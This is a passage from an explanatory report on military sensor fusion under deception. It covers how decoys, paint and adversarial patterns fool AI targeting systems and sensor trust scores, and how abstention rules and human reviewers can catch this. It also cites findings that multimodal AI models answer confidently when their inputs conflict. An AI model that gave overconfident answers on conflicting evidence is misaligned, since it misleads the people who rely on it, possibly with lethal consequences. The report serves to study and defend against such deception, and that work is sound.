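| Broken sensor | The same sensor keeps disagreeing with the others | It continues until a crew replaces the sensor |
| Real but unusual object | Nothing out of the ordinary | It may continue, but a close look confirms the object |
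| Deception | Similar disagreements appear where they help the enemy | It continues from the same direction and may stop from another |

### How much disagreement is normal

Suppose the three example sensors watch 10,000 spots, of which only 10 hold a real vehicle. If their errors are independent, they should on average report the following:

| Sensors that report a vehicle | Real vehicles | Empty spots |
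|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.3 | 0.01 |
| Two | 2.4 | 3 |
| One | 0.3 | 294 |
| None | 0.01 | 9,693 |

Even when nothing is wrong, the sensors disagree at about 300 spots in each scan, nearly always because one sensor has raised a false alarm. Chance typically moves the total by about 17 from one scan to the next. If the camera's false alarm rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, the total jumps to almost 500, which makes the fault obvious.

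Software should count each type of disagreement separately, because a deception that affects only the vehicles hardly changes the total number of disagreements. If new paint cuts the camera's detection rate from 90 to 30 percent, it adds about five disagreements, too few to notice among 300. But the average number of spots where the radar and the thermal camera report a vehicle and the camera does not rises from 1.8 to 6.7. Without the new paint, seven or more such spots would appear in only about one scan in 400.

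Real sensors can disagree much more often. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) combines a visible-light and an infrared camera to detect drones. In 16 to 22 percent of frames, only one camera detected anything. The formal conflict score, calculated much like K in Dempster's rule, was zero in those frames, presumably because a camera that detects nothing contributes no belief that could contradict the other camera's. A system that monitored only this score would miss the most common kind of disagreement.

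Engineers can also compare several models that read the same data. In *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, a Naval Postgraduate School project for the US Navy, Rowe (2023) argues that well-trained models should rarely disagree, so many disagreements suggest that someone has manipulated the data. The project used eight standard methods to identify ship types from US Coast Guard tracking data, then altered the data by varying amounts. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 100 to 99.7 percent, while some other methods lost a great deal of accuracy, so comparing their results could help reveal manipulation.

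However, Rowe assumes that it is very difficult to fool more than one model at once. The attacks of Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on this, because they fooled a model with patterns computed on a substitute model. Comparing models also helps little against a good decoy, because all the models read the same false data.

### Each sensor's recent record

A record of how often each sensor has agreed with the others helps to separate a chance error from a lasting fault. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, keep such a record for simulated cars and roadside sensors that share a picture of a city junction. Their software repeats four steps:

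1. It estimates what each sensor can see at that moment, allowing for buildings and vehicles in the way.
2. It compares the sensor's reports with the objects the sensor should have seen.
3. It adds agreements to a count α and disagreements to a count β, giving more weight to evidence it already trusts.
4. It calculates the sensor's trust as α / (α + β) and reduces the influence of sensors with low trust.

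Without the first step, a radar behind a hill would lose trust for missing a truck it could not have detected. A camera with 19 agreements and 3 disagreements has a trust score of 86 percent. Five more disagreements lower it to 70 percent, or to 51 percent if each of the five counts three times. Hallyburton and Pajic count disagreements more heavily than agreements, so that trust in a sensor falls faster than it rises. Their software flags doubtful objects but keeps tracking them, because later reports may show that they are real.

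In simulation, this removed 94 percent of the error that attacks had added, and the software identified compromised sensors with almost 90 percent accuracy. But trust depends on agreement between sensors, so several deceived sensors with matching reports can make an accurate one look unreliable. An enemy can also leave a sensor alone for weeks while it builds an excellent record, then deceive it on the day of an attack.

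A sensor's poor record does not show whether it is broken or being deceived. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that complex AI systems make foreign interference hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. A simple test is to point the sensor at a friendly vehicle in a known position. If it detects that vehicle normally, the problem is more likely to be at the disputed spot.

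### Where to send another sensor

Another look is most useful where it could change the decision. In the example, exactly two sensors report a vehicle at about five spots, each of which has a 45 percent chance of holding a real vehicle. A fourth sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise that chance to 99 percent if it detected a vehicle and lower it to 8 percent if it did not. Checking all 294 spots where only one sensor reports a vehicle would probably not find any.

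The new sensor should view the target from a different position. A second camera beside the first sees the same painted side of a dummy, while a drone on the other side may see the props holding it up.

Geng (2026), in *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, tested a rule of this kind on artificial scores that stood for audio, video and text. The software starts with two scores and requests the third only if they disagree or one is weak. It requested the third in 64 percent of cases and gave the same answers as a version that always requested it, because the final rule needs only two strong scores that agree and a third cannot overturn them. On a battlefield, a decoy that fools the first two sensors would never trigger another look under this rule, so an army also needs to randomly check some targets on which the sensors agree.

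### When decoys fill the queue

Suppose an analyst needs 10 minutes to review each symbol (an invented figure), and the enemy adds 100 decoys that always fool the camera and the radar but not the thermal camera:

| Rule for showing a vehicle | Real vehicles found | False alarms | Review time | Review time with 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 9 | 100 | 18 hours | 35 hours |
| Any one of three | almost 10 | 297 | 51 hours | 67 hours |
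| Two of three | 9.7 | 3 | 2 hours | 19 hours |
| All three | 7.3 | almost none | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours |

Decoys do the most damage to the two-of-three rule, which had worked best without them. An analyst using this rule could find almost 10 vehicles in two hours before the decoys were added, but now needs 19 hours to find the same vehicles among about 113 symbols. Where exactly two sensors report a vehicle, the chance that it is real drops from 45 percent to about 2 percent.

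As a group, however, the decoys are easy to notice. The camera and the radar normally outvote the thermal camera at about two spots, and now they do so at 100. Headquarters can tell that it is being deceived, but not which of those spots hold a real vehicle. It could change the rule and show only vehicles that the thermal camera and at least one other sensor report. The map would then have about 12 symbols, nine of them real. But the enemy could then hide the heat of its real vehicles, and if the thermal camera missed all ten, the new rule would find none, while the ordinary vote would still find eight.

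The US Army expects queues of this size. Colonel Jeff Pickler, whose unit tested an AI system during an exercise in Europe, spoke of processing "upwards of 1,500 targets a day", according to Dagens. The goal is for analysts and the AI to agree on 90 to 95 percent of targets, which would leave 75 to 150 disputed ones a day. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them would take 12.5 to 25 hours. A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence that the AI is accurate, because the rate would also be high if analysts approved everything.

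The time available may be shorter. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that one person did the planning for roughly 2,000 targets in two weeks, twice as many targets as in the 2003 Iraq war. Working 12-hour days, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar is promoting his company's product, but if he is right, the planner had little time to examine a disagreement between sensors.

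### Different decisions need different thresholds

How sure a headquarters needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If F is the cost of acting on a false target and M the cost of ignoring a real one, it should act when the probability of a real target exceeds

F / (F + M)

With invented costs, the thresholds might be:

| Decision | F | M | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a convoy | 1 | 99 | 1 percent |
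| Send a drone | 1 | 19 | 5 percent |
| Strike | 99 | 1 | 99 percent |

Without decoys, a report from all three sensors is 99.9 percent reliable, which is enough for a strike. A report from exactly two is 45 percent reliable, which justifies a warning and sending a drone. The 100 decoys reduce these figures to 88 and 2 percent, so a report from all three is no longer enough for a strike, and a report from two justifies only a warning. Software that shows every target above one fixed threshold cannot serve decisions about warnings, drones and strikes alike, so it should show each target's probability and the sensor reports behind it.

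The decision to strike also depends on facts that sensors may not reveal. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a paper on robots that work beside people, treats keeping a prediction and authorising an action as separate decisions. The distinction mattered in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and more sensors could have confirmed that without showing who was inside.

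### When the system should decline to answer

A system should decline to answer when the probability falls short of what the decision requires and no further report can arrive in time. It should also decline when conditions differ greatly from those in which engineers measured its error rates, because the probability is then unreliable. An unusual number of disagreements between sensors is also a good reason to decline.

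Whether declining to answer improves the results depends on how refusals are counted. Geng's rule answers only if two strong scores agree. It answered 59 percent of cases and was right in 92 percent of those. When Geng counted a refusal as correct in cases labeled ambiguous, the rule scored 79 percent and a majority vote scored 63 percent. With those cases left out and every refusal counted as an error, the rule scored 72 percent and the majority vote 83 percent. In some cases, one score pointed each way and the third was close to zero, so no rule could have done better than chance.

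Large models may need an explicit rule that makes them decline to answer when sensors disagree. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier findings that, when their inputs conflict, models that combine pictures, sound and text tend to answer anyway and are severely overconfident.

Headquarters also has to decide beforehand what happens after a refusal. For a strike, the sensible default is to hold fire. For a warning, it may be to warn the convoy anyway. The map should mark the spot as unresolved, since leaving it blank would suggest that nothing is there. An enemy that cannot make a convincing decoy may exploit this caution by making its real launcher look doubtful enough to avoid a strike.

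### Human review

A person usually has to handle the cases that software leaves unresolved. Reviewers can trust the machine too much, following wrong advice or overlooking what it did not flag. They can also trust it too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

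Wrong advice changed the cadets' answers in 3.9 percent of the easier trials with AI advice and the civilians' in 9.0 percent, but many of those trials contained correct advice. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates are 8 and 18 percent. Military training may explain the gap, but the civilians took the test three years earlier, and the cadets were students, not working analysts. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, although this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A system with a good reputation may therefore do more harm when an enemy deceives it.

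The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That number seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it is a poor measure of distrust. A clearer example of distrust came in 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

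AI advice may help least when people need it most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it got wrong.

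Reviewers' performance also depends on which model they check. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that human review significantly reduced false matches, but the reviewers' error rate varied nearly twofold between four commercial programs, even when the programs performed about equally well. An army therefore has to test the model and its reviewers together. The test should include rare targets. Research by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found that people, including newly trained airport screeners, often miss rare items.

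One promising remedy is for analysts to judge the image before seeing the model's label. People rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes regularly sending people a sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle alone, though it has not yet tested this design. Both remedies require the original image. The philosopher David Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that patterns that fool a model usually do not fool people, but that a sensor which processes its own data may not keep the image.

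Military practice still relies heavily on final approval by a person. The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) all said that a human operator decides whether to strike. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited in the article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The software has probably changed since then, but the gap was a good reason to let people overrule it.

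Human approval means little if the person cannot investigate the recommendation. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the people who make the final decision often lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation.

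### Who answers for civilian harm

Suppose an enemy places a decoy launcher near an apartment block, the sensors identify it as real, and a commander approves a strike that kills residents. The attacker is still bound by its legal duties, which include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) explains that countermeasures against AI are generally lawful ruses of war and do not reduce those duties. *The Law of Armed Conflict* (Blank, 2025) states that the duties of precaution and proportionality stay the same when the technology an army relies on becomes unavailable. A commander whose radar is jammed therefore has to verify the target by other means or hold fire.

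It is less clear when the deceiver becomes responsible too. The Oslo Manual, a group of experts' statement of the law, says that a person who "wrests control" of a weapon assumes responsibility for its use, according to the degree and duration of that control. A hacker who takes over an enemy drone and steers it into a market is plainly conducting an attack. A decoy only influences someone else's decision. Corn, in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, finds this much harder to call control and warns that doing so could arguably free the side that fires from its own duty of care. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* suggests that deflecting a weapon without directing it at another target may not be an attack.

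Kwik's proposed test is whether the harm was foreseeable. If a pattern makes an autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, the deaths are easy to foresee, and the main duty to take precautions could pass to whoever made the pattern. Paint that hides a tank in a wood creates no such obvious danger. Many cases lie in between, such as the dummy paratroopers that the Allies dropped over inhabited parts of Normandy in 1944. The test is not settled law, and Kwik warns that as long as the law is unclear, each side can accuse the other of being the attacker. The test would work better if responsibility could be shared, so that the side that put a decoy beside homes could answer for that choice and the side that fired could answer for ignoring a thermal camera that found no heat.

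Investigators can establish this only if the system recorded both the disagreement and whether the commander saw it. At the congressional hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether an AI system's decisions can be audited afterwards. Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing said that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians. That ability has probably shrunk. In February 2026 the Pentagon cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times.
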